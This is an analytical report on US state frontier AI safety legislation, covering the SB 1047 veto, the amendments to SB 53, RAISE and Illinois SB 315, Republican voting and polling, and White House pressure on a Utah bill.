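Newsom, a Democrat, vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024, five weeks before the election, while Biden was president and his AI order was in force. A Democrat had written the bill and a Democratic legislature had passed it. The veto is the strongest single fact against a purely partisan account of the retreat from frontier safety policy.

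### The veto of SB 1047

Legislators had weakened SB 1047 somewhat before it reached Newsom. They amended it after suggestions from Anthropic, according to Consumer Watchdog's *CA AI Bills Get Watered Down As They Move to Senate Floor*. Tech Policy Press' *California SB 1047 Watchdog or Lapdog* complained that the bill no longer created a planned state agency or let the Attorney General sue over negligent safety practices before they caused harm. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, later said the company had "mixed feelings" about the bill because its precise tests might prove rigid and soon go out of date, according to KQED's *SF's Anthropic Backs California AI Safety Bill After Newsom Vetoed 1st Attempt*.

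The changes did not satisfy most of the industry. According to San Francisco Public Press' *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, 165 companies and organisations registered opposition. OpenAI, Google, Meta and Andreessen Horowitz opposed the bill, as did prominent Democrats including Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker of the House, and Zoe Lofgren, who represents part of Silicon Valley in Congress. Elon Musk, who had endorsed Trump that July, supported the bill. The dispute split both the Democratic Party and the technology industry, and some of the investors who later joined the tech-right coalition opposed the bill, as Pelosi did.

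In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objected mainly that the bill selected models by cost and computing power rather than by the risks they posed. He wrote that small specialised models might be just as dangerous, so a law covering only the largest could give the public a "false sense of security". He also complained that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large model, whether or not anyone used it in a high-risk setting.

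This objection can't fully explain the veto, because it applies equally to SB 53, which the governor signed a year later. SB 53 also selects models by computing power, so it too leaves out small, dangerous models, and its heaviest duties apply only to companies with large revenues.

Two other passages in the message are a better guide to what Newsom did later. He wanted any law to be based on an empirical study of where AI capabilities were heading, and he soon commissioned one. He opened by noting that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies, and he warned against curtailing innovation. CalChamber, the state's chamber of commerce, thanked him and said the bill would have risked California's place as a global hub of innovation.

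Newsom agreed with the bill's author that "we cannot afford to wait for a major catastrophe", and wrote that developers must adopt safety protocols and that bad actors must face severe, enforceable consequences. He thought a California-only approach might well be justified, especially if Congress did not act. But he noted that the federal AI Safety Institute was developing guidance on national security risks. In September 2024, a Democratic governor could therefore present federal safety work as one reason California did not need this particular bill. By the time SB 53 reached him, the Trump administration had renamed the institute and changed its mission.

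### The expert report and the audits in SB 53

After the veto, Newsom convened the Joint California Policy Working Group on AI Frontier Models, a panel of experts that published its final report in June 2025. The panel called its approach "trust but verify", meaning that companies should disclose how they manage risks and outsiders should be able to check. Senator Scott Wiener based his July expansion of SB 53 on these recommendations. A release from his office also described the bill as writing into law promises that Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had already made.

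Wiener had learned from the veto, and he removed one of the industry's main objections before negotiations on the expanded bill began. SB 53 would not make developers liable for harm caused by their models, and he ended one social media message about the new provisions with the words "No liability", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*.

The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, led by the Democrat Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, then made the bill stricter. Its analysis for the July 16 hearing, *SB 53* (2025), proposed yearly third-party audits and cited the expert panel's advice on outside assessments. The audits would start in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The committee also proposed a $100 million revenue threshold to spare startups, and a requirement that developers disclose whether they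 could shut down their models.

Lawmakers removed the audits from SB 53 within two months. The bill passed the Assembly Appropriations Committee with amendments on August 29, and the Assembly amended it again on the floor on September 5, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53*. The floor amendments were large enough that the bill had to return to Bauer-Kahan's committee for another hearing.

Her committee's analysis for that hearing, also titled *SB 53* (2025), states the reason for the cuts plainly: "To address opposition concerns". Besides deleting the audits, legislators had:

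- cut the maximum penalty from 10 million dollars to 1 million;
- removed contractors from the whistleblower protections;
- made companies' assessments of the risks of internal use confidential;
- barred cities and counties from writing their own rules for frontier models.

The September 5 amendments broadened the bill in one respect, by lowering the number of deaths required for a catastrophe from 100 to 50. Bauer-Kahan had asked Wiener at a hearing why the figure should be 100.

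It is much harder to establish who asked for each cut. Wiener's communications director, Erik Mebust, told the San Francisco Public Press that the changes came out of discussions with the governor's office, technology companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics. He said Anthropic had given technical assistance and Wiener had talked with TechNet, a technology trade group. Wiener said he could not recall many of the details, and his staff declined to say who had made individual edits. A later Public Press article reported that the legislature had also refused to release records of industry contacts, citing an exemption that protects lawmakers' correspondence.

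We therefore know that the cuts answered industry objections and that Newsom's office took part in the discussions. We do not know whether his office asked for the removal of the audits that his own experts' advice had inspired. It may not have needed to, because Newsom had already vetoed one bill and Wiener could guess what would lead to a second veto.

If the cuts were meant to win the trade groups' support, they largely failed. The September analysis lists the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress as opposed, and TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and the Computer & Communications Industry Association as opposed unless legislators amended the bill further. The committee warned that some groups might not have had time to update their positions. Google took no public position. Anthropic had spent $200,000 on lobbying over the bill and endorsed it in early September,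 after the last cuts. Amodei praised the bill for distinguishing between large and small companies.

OpenAI argued in a letter to Newsom that California should treat any company complying with a federal or international framework as complying with state law. SB 53 includes a narrow version of this, which lets the state accept an equivalent federal rule on incident reports. The record contains little other evidence of federal influence on the cuts to the bill. The White House's July threat to withhold funds may have worried legislators, but none of the participants quoted on the amendments cited it as a reason for removing audits or lowering fines.

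Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after he vetoed SB 1047. In his signing statement, he wrote that California was protecting its residents "while pressing the federal government to act on national standards". The federal retreat had become an argument for signing, but SB 53 was also milder than the vetoed bill, which made it much easier to sign.

### Hochul's rewriting of RAISE

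In New York, the industry lost in the legislature but had much more success with the governor. NetChoice, a technology trade group, and the American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups backed by Andreessen Horowitz, lobbied against RAISE, but the legislature passed it on June 12, 2025. Legislators had received 79 letters about the bill, 73 of them in support, by the San Francisco Public Press's count. The two groups then pressed Hochul to reject it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tech Groups Ramp Up Lobbying With NY Gov. Hochul on AI Measure* (2025).

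New York's procedure gave the lobbyists time. A governor can leave a bill unsigned for months, then offer to sign it if legislators agree to pass changes, called chapter amendments, in the next session. Hochul left the RAISE Act unsigned until December. The American Innovators Network spent more than $300,000 opposing AI regulation in the state during 2025, according to Lapowsky's *New York's governor is trying to turn the RAISE Act*. The group also sent New Yorkers text messages against the bill. Alphabet and Meta concentrated their state lobbying on bills like RAISE, according to Bloomberg Government's *Big Tech Spends Big on NY AI Regulation Lobbying* (2025).

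Hochul was also raising money for her 2026 re-election. Dayen reported in the American Prospect that Ron Conway, a technology investor who had opposed the bill for months, and Tech:NYC, an association of the city's technology companies, held fundraisers for her. But Assemblymember Alex Bores, who wrote the bill with State Senator Andrew Gounardes, also co-hosted one, which raised nearly $250,000. Dayen's sources suspected that she had left the bill pending so she could raise money from both sides. Her spokesperson, Kristin Devoe, told Lapowsky that campaign donations have no effect on government decisions.

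On December 9, Hochul sent legislators a draft that replaced the whole bill with SB 53's text, almost word for word. The draft removed the ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk, extended the reporting deadline to 15 days and capped fines at 1 million dollars. Route Fifty's *Hochul and legislative leaders play game of chicken with AI regulations* (2025) reported that legislators took the draft as a final offer, and that a veto looked likely because they would not accept a plain copy of California's law.

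The draft closely matched a request from the industry. Julie Samuels, who leads Tech:NYC, argued that if New York adopted California's framework, "we've just created a national standard". Yet Lapowsky's sources said Hochul had gone further than Tech:NYC wanted, since the association had told lawmakers that it preferred some of RAISE's wording to SB 53's. That is hard to explain if she was simply doing what the industry asked. One source guessed instead that the super PAC Leading the Future, which had just begun running advertisements against Bores, "scared her", but called this a gut reaction.

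When Hochul signed the bill, she objected that it imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity", according to *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation* (Berman and Oberfield, 2025). This is a fair criticism of the release ban, which left a court to decide what risk was unreasonable, but it does not explain why she wanted to cut the fines, which were specific.

Trump's order against state AI laws can't have prompted the request for California's wording, because companies had been asking for it since before he announced the order. Hochul sent her draft the same week as the announcement, two days before Trump signed the order on December 11, and she presented her position as a response to federal inaction. The order may have given her more leverage with legislators, who now had to consider that the federal government might challenge whatever they passed.

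Legislators still won some concessions. They kept the 72-hour deadline, added the requirement that frameworks describe safety measures "in detail", and secured the new office in the Department of Financial Services. They also won a higher fine for repeat violations, although Hochul reportedly preferred a flat $1 million, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Hochul signed on December 19, eight days after Trump's order. She said in her press release that the law created a "unified benchmark" among leading technology states while the federal government lagged, as quoted in Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025).

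Bores said the sponsors had shown that SB 53 was "merely a first step" and not a ceiling, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025). His fellow sponsor Gounardes was franker a few weeks later, telling the San Francisco Public Press that venture capitalists had put heavy pressure on the negotiators. He said Hochul's office had insisted on keeping the California text and the sponsors had failed to persuade it otherwise.

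Hochul had already signed the original bill when the amendments were introduced in January 2026, so the stricter text would have taken effect if the legislature had not passed them. New York's Democratic legislators still chose the milder law and passed the amendments, which she signed in March. Presumably they wanted to keep their bargain with her, because a governor will be slower to sign the next bill if legislators break a deal over this one.

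### Amendments and endorsements in Illinois

Illinois passed its law much faster. State Senator Mary Edly-Allen and Representative Daniel Didech, both Democrats, sponsored SB 315. Its frontier provisions became public on May 13, 2026, and the House gave the bill its final approval two weeks later.

OpenAI had already backed a separate Illinois bill on developers' liability, SB 3444. In April, Caitlin Niedermeyer of its Global Affairs team told a state Senate committee that Illinois, California and New York could lead by adopting "aligned frameworks". According to *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (Dougherty, 2026), she still thought the federal government was well placed to lead on frontier safety, but said aligned state laws could help set a national direction.

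Illinois's SB 315 followed the California and New York template and added yearly audits. OpenAI and Anthropic both testified in its favour. OpenAI had opposed similar bills before, according to *As the state AI patchwork grows in 2026* (2026), a review by the startup advocacy group Engine. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* reports that OpenAI uses the term "reverse federalism" for the strategy of having a few large states set rules that become a national standard in practice.

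The audits drew most of the opposition. Ninia Linero of TechNet objected that Illinois would require private firms to make highly subjective judgements about AI safety without national standards or certifications. Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network called the audits an expensive requirement for startups (Schweikert, 2026, *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances*). His complaint about cost doesn't fit the bill well, because only developers with more than 500 million dollars in revenue have to hire an auditor. Kudon said 500 million dollars was "not that much money" given how quickly AI was growing.

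He also complained that the audits broke an understanding that all three states would follow the same framework in the first year of frontier legislation. Five months earlier, his group had been fighting RAISE, but once the industry had a common template, it could defend that template against stricter states.

Republicans had a documented influence on the Illinois text. John Curran, the Senate Republican leader, pointed out that nothing in the bill would stop his next-door neighbour from working as an auditor. Legislators responded by defining who could do the audits, what they should cover and how to protect confidential information, which made the audit requirement more precise and probably easier to enforce. Senate Republicans, Anthropic, the nonprofit Secure AI and the state's emergency management agency asked for or recommended changes in this round of amendments. The amendments also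 delayed some duties until 2028, required large developers to file disclosure statements and pay fees, and clarified that the bill gave private citizens no new right to sue.

California had planned to wait until 2030 for enough auditors to appear. Didech said Illinois had found that small specialist firms and the large accounting firms could already do the work, so sponsors were comfortable keeping the audit clause (Schweikert, 2026, *Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*). Ten months after California's cuts, Didech could also now cite Anthropic's Mythos model as a sign that the dangers were real.

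Pritzker signed the bill on July 6, 2026, with Anthropic representatives present. He said Congress and the president should have passed similar legislation, but that many of them were "captive to special interests" that profit when the industry has no rules.

### Industry pressure or laws built to last

The governors may have retreated under pressure from the industry, without any change of party, or they may have softened the bills to get laws that would survive. The positions of four organisations over three years help to distinguish these explanations.

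| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Suggested amendments to SB 1047 and had "mixed feelings" about it | Endorsed SB 53 after the cuts; welcomed RAISE once Hochul had negotiated it down | Supported SB 315 and sought amendments |
| OpenAI | Opposed SB 1047 | Asked California to accept compliance with federal or international frameworks; welcomed the negotiated RAISE | Supported SB 315, including its audits |
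| TechNet | Opposed SB 1047 | Opposed SB 53 unless amended | Objected to SB 315's audits |
| American Innovators Network | – | Opposed RAISE | Objected to SB 315's audits and its departure from the template |

The best evidence for pressure is the California committee's statement that the bill shrank to meet opponents' concerns, and Gounardes's account of the talks in New York. The cuts also match the objections. A regulated company would want lower fines, fewer protected whistleblowers and less disclosure, and none of these changes makes a statute harder to overturn. Dayen describes a strategy of lobbying for federal obstacles to state laws while fighting the same laws in state capitols.

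But nobody has shown that a donation or a threat changed a particular clause. Hochul had donors on both sides, and Newsom could have pleased most of the trade groups more by vetoing SB 53 as well.

However, Newsom asked for evidence, received it and signed a bill based on it, roughly as he had promised in his veto message. Hochul wanted a shared benchmark, and matching laws do have a legal advantage. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine expected the federal government to attack state laws partly by arguing that they create a "patchwork" that burdens interstate commerce. That argument is weaker if the states impose nearly the same duties.

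The firm also expected a First Amendment challenge arguing that forcing companies to publish safety frameworks is compelled speech. Both governors kept the publication duties, which are the most exposed to that challenge, and in New York Hochul removed the release ban, which regulates what a company does with its product. I would expect different cuts if either governor was trying mainly to protect the law in court.

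OpenAI's argument for a national standard appeals to both camps. The three states have about 20 percent of the country's population but roughly 40 percent of its AI market, by Illinois lawmakers' estimate. A large developer is unlikely to run a separate safety programme for each state, and Congress could later copy rules that companies already follow. A governor who signs a modest state law therefore comes close to setting national policy.

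But copying adds less protection than it appears to. Lapowsky found that because the leading developers already had to comply with SB 53 in California, repeating it in New York would mainly give a second attorney general the power to punish violations. This would help if California enforces its law weakly. Copying the law also costs companies little and gives them an argument against any state that wants to go further. One of Lapowsky's sources feared that SB 53, which its supporters had meant as a floor, would "suddenly become the ceiling".

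Illinois is the first real test of that fear, and the template did not stop its legislature from going further. Legislators added the audits that California had deleted, despite the objection that this broke the pattern, and OpenAI and Anthropic still supported the bill. Jonathan Iwry, who studies AI governance at the University of Pennsylvania, thought sponsors had chosen what was "politically achievable", and wondered whether such laws would lead to stronger ones or become the long-term norm. The audits are limited, but they are some evidence that such laws will lead to stronger ones.

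Industry pressure seems to be the better explanation for what was cut, while the wish for a workable law explains why the governors signed anything. Both influences operated within the Democratic Party. This fits the prediction that laws pass only in a form that large developers accept, though the terms they accepted became stricter between 2025 and 2026.

Partisan turnover may well have mattered in New York by strengthening the companies' position. With a friendly White House and a Congress considering a moratorium, they could realistically hope to escape state rules altogether, and could hold out for weaker ones. But this can't explain the veto of SB 1047, which came before the election, and it fits Illinois badly. Legislators there passed the strictest of the three laws five months after Trump's order, when the federal threat to state laws was more concrete than it had been during the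 negotiations over SB 53.

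## Votes and opinion polls by party

Illinois Democrats passed the strictest of the three frontier safety laws with Republican votes they did not need. Those votes are direct evidence about whether elected Republicans outside Washington oppose such laws.

### Republican votes in Illinois

The Illinois Senate passed SB 315 by 52 votes to 5 on May 21, 2026, and the House passed it by 110 to 0 six days later, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*. These totals are not broken down by party, but the number of seats each party holds gives a minimum for Republican support. The Illinois General Assembly's *Senate Members* lists 40 Democrats and 19 Republicans, so at least 12 Republican senators voted yes. Its *House Members* lists 78 Democrats and 40 Republicans, so at least 32 House Republicans did too.

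| Chamber | Democratic seats | Republican seats | Yes | No | Did not vote | Fewest possible Republican yes votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Senate | 40 | 19 | 52 | 5 | 2 | 52 − 40 = 12 |
| House | 78 | 40 | 110 | 0 | 8 | 110 − 78 = 32 |

At least 63 percent of Republican senators and 80 percent of Republican representatives voted for the bill. These minimums assume that every Democrat voted yes, so the true shares would be higher if any Democrat was absent or voted no.

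Republicans also supported the bill in committee. John Curran, the Senate Republican leader, and three other Republicans joined a 13 to 0 vote for one of its main amendments (Illinois General Assembly, *Senate Committee Vote*, 2026). The House committee approved the bill 12 to 0, with yes votes from the Republicans John Cabello, C.D. Davidsmeyer and Norine Hammond (Illinois General Assembly, *House Committee Roll Call*, 2026).

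Eleven Republicans also signed on as sponsors, including Curran and Tony McCombie, the House Republican leader. At the start of the legislative term, McCombie had complained that Democrats shut her party out of negotiations on major legislation, according to Capitol News Illinois. Seven of the eight Republican senators who sponsored the bill added their names only after the Senate had passed it. Their sponsorship could no longer help it pass there, so they presumably wanted some of the credit.

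Illinois Republican senators do not always vote with the majority. Nine days after the Senate passed SB 315, it split 39 to 19 on House Bill 5228, and the 19 noes match the number of Republican seats. Illinois General Assembly's *Senate Vote* (2026) shows that at least six of the eight Republican senators who sponsored SB 315 voted no on HB 5228. Because they opposed the majority on a bill they could not stop, their support for SB 315 is stronger evidence that they favored it.

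On May 25 the House voted 66 to 29 to suspend one of its rules and advance SB 315. Only eight members did not vote for the bill two days later, so at least 21 of the 29 who opposed the suspension voted for the bill itself.

### Why a yes vote was easy

Democrats kept veto-proof majorities in both chambers after the 2024 election, according to CGFA (2024), the legislature's forecasting and research commission. Republicans could not have blocked SB 315, so voting against it would not have changed the policy. A legislator who votes for a popular bill that is certain to pass might still decline to schedule it if his own party ran the chamber.

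Schweikert reported that the bill's sponsors had also clarified the audit clause, partly at the request of Senate Republicans. Curran, who had criticised that clause, voted for one of the amendments on May 20 and became a chief co-sponsor a week later. The changes probably won some votes. But the sponsors kept the yearly audits, the most demanding provision in any of the three enacted laws, and Republicans still voted for the bill.

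Republicans could also vote yes without opposing the largest companies that the bill would regulate, because OpenAI and Anthropic both supported it. On the day of the House vote, OpenAI released a voluntary governance framework designed to fit the rules of all three states, according to Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* (2026). The main opponents were trade groups, which had less at stake than the developers.

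Federal pressure was also weak. Trump had ordered a campaign against state AI laws in December 2025, but by mid-June the White House had given no sign that it would sue any state or withhold money, the Associated Press reported in *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (ABC News, 2026). At the time of the Senate vote, Trump was also considering a second order, on how developers should report powerful models to federal officials. A Republican legislator in Illinois could reasonably think SB 315 was close to what the president was considering.

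The Associated Press took the near-unanimous vote as a sign that members of Trump's party would work with Democrats to fill the gap left by the federal government. That seems right, but only to a point. The Illinois votes are strong evidence that Republican legislators do not reject frontier safety laws on principle, but much weaker evidence of what they would do with a majority or after a call from the White House. Votes in Republican-controlled chambers, such as the committee vote on a frontier bill in Utah, are a better test of that.

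The Illinois vote also doesn't show how Republicans voted in California and New York. Establishing whether Republicans in all three states behaved alike requires the same count by party for the roll calls on SB 1047, SB 53 and the June 2025 version of RAISE. SB 1047 matters most because California's legislators voted on it before the election and before the tech-right coalition had any federal power.

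### The US Senate's 99 to 1 vote

On July 1, 2025, almost a year before Illinois legislators passed SB 315, the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation from Trump's budget bill. The House had already passed the bill with the moratorium in it.

Republicans held 53 seats and the Democratic caucus 47. Subtracting the caucus's seats from the votes for removal, as for Illinois, shows that at least 52 Republicans voted to remove a provision their own leaders had put forward. Far fewer objected to it. The Markup attributed the defeat to "a handful of Republicans" and united Democratic opposition. With all 47 Democratic votes against the moratorium, four Republicans were enough to make a majority of 51. Once the other Republicans knew they would lose, voting to keep the moratorium would have achieved nothing and given opponents something to use against them.

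Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee was the most important Republican senator to break with the party over the moratorium. She had negotiated a shorter version with Ted Cruz of Texas, its main Republican supporter in the Senate, but then abandoned the deal and moved to strip the provision. Thom Tillis of North Carolina cast the only vote to keep it. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene celebrated the result, writing that "Federalism is preserved and humans are safe for now".

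The dissenters argued that a moratorium would let deepfake videos spread, endanger jobs and infringe on states' rights. None of these reasons concerns catastrophic harm from frontier models. The moratorium would have covered AI regulation in general, and Stanford researchers counted 131 such rules enacted by 43 states since 2016. A senator could therefore vote to protect a state's deepfake law without a view on safety frameworks. The coalition against the moratorium was just as mixed, ranging from the Teamsters union and the NAACP to the National Association of Evangelicals.

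Senate Republicans had already tried to save the moratorium by weakening it. They shortened it to five years and applied it only to states that wanted a share of $500 million in new federal money for AI infrastructure and broadband. These concessions suggest that the leadership was short of votes, but also that many Republicans would accept some version of the moratorium. Trump pursued the same aim by executive order five months later.

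The Illinois Republicans did more than the senators, though the votes in the two chambers look similar. The Illinois Republicans voted for new duties on developers, and their leaders cosponsored the bill, while the senators only declined to stop others from legislating.

### What Republican and Democratic voters want

Party differences among voters are small on most questions about AI safety rules, but several of the polls' sponsors want such rules. Gallup ran a survey in September 2025 with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a nonprofit concerned with American technological competitiveness. Public Citizen, a consumer group that campaigns for AI regulation, included the results in its *AI Polling Memo* (2026). The Hill's *Majority of Republicans support mandatory AI testing* (2026) covers a May 2026 poll released by Americans for Responsible Innovation, which also advocates safeguards.

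The AI Policy Institute, a Washington group that favours stricter rules, conducted the poll reported in the Star-Telegram's *How do Democrats, Republicans feel about AI?* Vanderbilt University, which has no comparable stake in the outcome, ran the March 2026 survey reported in Axios' *Vanderbilt poll finds bipartisan support for AI regulations* (2026).

| Poll | What respondents supported | Democrats | Republicans |
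|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup and Special Competitive Studies Project | Government rules for AI safety and data security, even if AI develops more slowly | 88% | 79% |
| Vanderbilt University | Regulating AI | 56% | 61% |
| Americans for Responsible Innovation | Mandatory testing, instead of voluntary testing or none | – | 71% |
| AI Policy Institute | A formal government review of the most advanced models before wide release | 76% | 64% |

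A majority of Republicans supported regulation in every poll. Democrats were more supportive in two of the three polls that allow a comparison, by 9 and 12 points, while Republicans were more supportive by 5 points in the third, from Vanderbilt. Overall support was also lowest in the Vanderbilt poll, perhaps because its question was about regulation in general, and people often like a specific safeguard more than the word "regulation".

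The questions have other weaknesses. Gallup combined AI safety with data security, which many people may care about for reasons unrelated to frontier models. The three answers in the Americans for Responsible Innovation poll add up to 100 percent, so respondents apparently could not say they were unsure. On a subject as unfamiliar as model testing, omitting that option will make opinions look firmer than they are.

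The AI Policy Institute polled 1,007 likely voters on June 10 and 11, 2026. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), its report on the poll, includes a chapter titled "Partisan differences are negligible". Voters chose mandatory safety and security standards over every alternative, including no regulation and a ban. The margin of error was 4.2 points for the whole sample, but it is larger for smaller groups, in proportion to one divided by the square root of the group's size. It is about 7 points (4.2 × √3) for a party that makes up a third of the sample, and about 10 points for the difference between two such parties. A poll of this size could therefore miss a real party gap almost as large as the one in the institute's other survey.

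### The 86 percent who want independent safety standards

In a national poll of adults that Quinnipiac University released on September 30, 2026, 86 percent supported requiring AI developers to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", and 9 percent opposed this. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes the survey as a collaboration with the university's schools of computing and business, so no advocacy group was behind it.

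Even without a breakdown by party, a result this one-sided limits how many Republicans can have opposed the standards. Suppose that only a quarter of the adults were Republicans, which is a low guess, and that everyone who opposed the standards or gave no opinion was a Republican. Then 36 percent of Republicans (9 in 25) opposed the standards, 20 percent gave no opinion, and 44 percent supported them. Even on these extreme assumptions, more Republicans were in favour than against, and the real margin was almost certainly much larger.

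These people say they want stricter rules than the states enacted. California, New York and Illinois let each developer set its own limits on risk. No state requires a model to meet an independent safety standard or requires the government to review a model before release. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 64 percent of Republicans supported requiring that review. In Quinnipiac's poll, 30 percent of respondents wanted American AI companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and another 47 percent wanted them to slow down.

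Respondents do not have to consider who would write the standards or what compliance would cost, so we cannot infer that 86 percent of Americans would have supported SB 1047. Still, these results make it hard to argue that legislators weakened their bills because voters had lost interest in safety. Public demand was also high before the election. In September 2024, the month Newsom vetoed the bill, 72 percent of Americans told YouGov that they wanted more regulation of the AI industry, according to Public Citizen's memo. The questions are too different to show whether support has risen since then, but there is no sign that it collapsed, as it would have in a general retreat among voters.

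Competition with China does not seem to change many minds. In December 2025, a week after Trump signed his order against state AI laws, Fox News published a survey that asked registered voters to choose between a careful approach to AI and rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China. Eight in ten chose caution (Balara 2025). Republicans and conservatives were more likely than Democrats and liberals to favour speed, but majorities in every group chose caution.

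Party differences are wider on some other AI questions. In a survey of 1,330 citizens by the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), 50 percent of employed Democrats and 32 percent of employed Republicans worried that they would lose their job or some of their hours because of AI. That 18-point gap is larger than any in the table on safety rules.

### Preemption and the parties' reputations

Voters are less sure which level of government should make the rules. Fox News found little agreement on who should regulate AI. In a June 2026 survey by the AI Policy Institute, overriding state AI laws had the least support of the proposals tested, but the result should be read with some caution because the institute supports regulation. Support for safety standards does not necessarily mean support for state laws, since a voter can want strict rules and prefer that Congress write them.

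Voters also see a difference between the parties on AI that their own preferences would not predict. The day before it published its AI poll, Quinnipiac released a survey of registered voters in which 71 percent preferred candidates who support stricter AI guardrails. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), 42 percent thought the Democratic Party would handle AI better and 29 percent chose the Republican Party. The remaining 29 percent saw no difference or had no opinion, the largest such share on any of the seven issues in the poll, compared with 9 percent on immigration.

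AI was therefore less firmly attached to either party than the other issues, even after almost two years of deregulation under Trump. Republican politicians who supported frontier safety rules would probably have had little to fear from their own voters. They might also have had little to gain, because polls that ask directly about AI don't measure how many people would change their vote over it. That leaves elected officials a good deal of room to listen to donors, companies or the White House instead of voters.

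## Frontier safety bills in Republican-led states

Republicans hold the governor's office and most legislative seats in Utah, Tennessee and Nebraska. In January 2026, Republican legislators in each state filed a frontier safety bill closely resembling the California and New York laws. White House officials intervened against all three, and none became law. Party affiliation can't explain a dispute between Republican legislators and a Republican president, so these states are the best test of whether the tech-right coalition had an effect separate from party.

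A fourth bill, introduced by a Michigan Republican in June 2025, stalled without any reported contact from the White House. If bills like this often fail without White House involvement, the failures in other states are weaker evidence of federal pressure.

| | Utah HB 286 | Tennessee SB 2171 | Nebraska LB 1083 | Michigan HB 4668 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Republican sponsor | Doug Fiefia | Ken Yager | Tanya Storer | Sarah Lightner |
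| Child-safety part | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reported White House contact | Calls to the sponsor and a memo | Phone call, confirmed by the sponsor | Talks with lawmakers, according to unnamed sources | None |
| Fate | No floor vote | Narrowed; passed the House but not the Senate | Replaced with a chatbot bill, which then lapsed | Still in committee in March 2026 |

### The Utah bill and the one-sentence memo

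Fiefia, a former Google employee, modelled HB 286 on California's SB 53. The bill, *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (Utah Legislature, 2026), had nearly the same thresholds and reporting deadlines, protected whistleblowers, and required the same kind of safety framework, called a public safety plan. Its maximum penalties matched New York's.

Fiefia went further than California in some respects. Unlike the three enacted laws, his bill would have required large developers to report stolen model weights even if the theft hurt nobody. His largest addition was a second plan, covering chatbots that have at least a million monthly users and that minors are likely to use. In it, the developer would have had to explain how it deals with the risk that its chatbot causes a minor's death, injury or severe emotional distress.

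Caden Rosenbaum of the Libertas Institute, a libertarian-leaning group in Utah, told Deseret News (2026) that companies would find the extra requirements very difficult to meet. *Utah's AI bill is everything David Sacks asked for*, a Model Republic article critical of the White House, called the bill "light-touch" because companies would still have set their own safety rules.

On January 27, Fiefia presented the bill to a House committee alongside the actor Joseph Gordon-Levitt and Scott Wisor of the Secure AI Project, a nonprofit that promotes such laws. TechNet and the Abundance Institute, a Utah think tank, spoke against it. All eight members present voted for the bill and two were absent, according to the Utah Legislature's *Minutes of the House Economic Development and Workforce Services Standing Committee* (2026).

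On February 5, the Utah House "circled" HB 286, putting it on hold. A week later, the White House Office of Intergovernmental Affairs sent legislative leaders a one-sentence memo, *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026). The office was "categorically opposed" to the bill, which it called "an unfixable bill that goes against the Administration's AI Agenda". It gave no legal argument and asked for no changes.

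Utah's Republican governor, Spencer Cox, responded a week later at a governors' summit in Washington. According to KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026), he said that "regulation should be left to the states" and promised to act against companies that sold sexualised chatbots to children. But he said building a model in competition with China was a different matter. He defended the state's power to protect children much more clearly than he defended the frontier duties in HB 286.

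House Speaker Mike Schultz told Deseret News (2026) on March 2 that the bill would probably not get a floor vote because it "went well beyond protecting kids". The bill went back to the Rules Committee the next day and died when the session ended on March 6.

### How much the White House changed in Utah

The memo can't have caused the first delay to HB 286, because the House put the bill on hold seven days before the date on the memo, according to the bill history in PRIA's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026). Utah Public Radio's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* puts the two events in the opposite order, but the recorded dates are more reliable.

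However, White House officials had been calling Fiefia before they wrote to his leaders. Axios' *Scoop* on the memo, published three days after the memo's date, cites a source who said officials had urged him over the previous two weeks to drop the bill. If the source is right, the calls began around February 1, shortly before the House put the bill on hold. One official reportedly said nothing Fiefia did would satisfy him. Fiefia told Deseret News that he had engaged with the White House at "every stage of the bill".

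The state's legislative leaders also had their own doubts. Kirk Cullimore, the Senate majority leader and sponsor of most of Utah's earlier AI laws, told Deseret News (2026) in January that the state should use "a super light touch" on how companies develop AI, and that he preferred to regulate particular uses. He also warned that HB 286 could "conflict with the intent of the executive order", Trump's December order against state AI laws. So he already had both an objection on principle and a concern about Washington. Senate leaders believed that the White House had "backed away" from challenging Utah's existing AI laws, and passing a frontier law might have reopened that dispute.

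After the memo, the leaders began to talk about national security. Mike McKell, the bill's Senate sponsor, told reporters that the White House had raised it, but did not explain the concern when asked. *As White House blocks Utah AI bill* (Cabrera, 2026) reports that Schultz said he could understand the administration's worries about states legislating on national security. The objection seems to have come from the White House, and this is better evidence of its influence than the memo's date.

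Utah's House leaders had broken with Trump on AI policy before. FOX 13 News' *Utah lawmakers break with Trump, oppose AI moratorium in 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* reported that in 2025 they signed a letter against the federal moratorium on state AI laws. They were willing to defend the state's general right to legislate, but they did not use that right for this bill.

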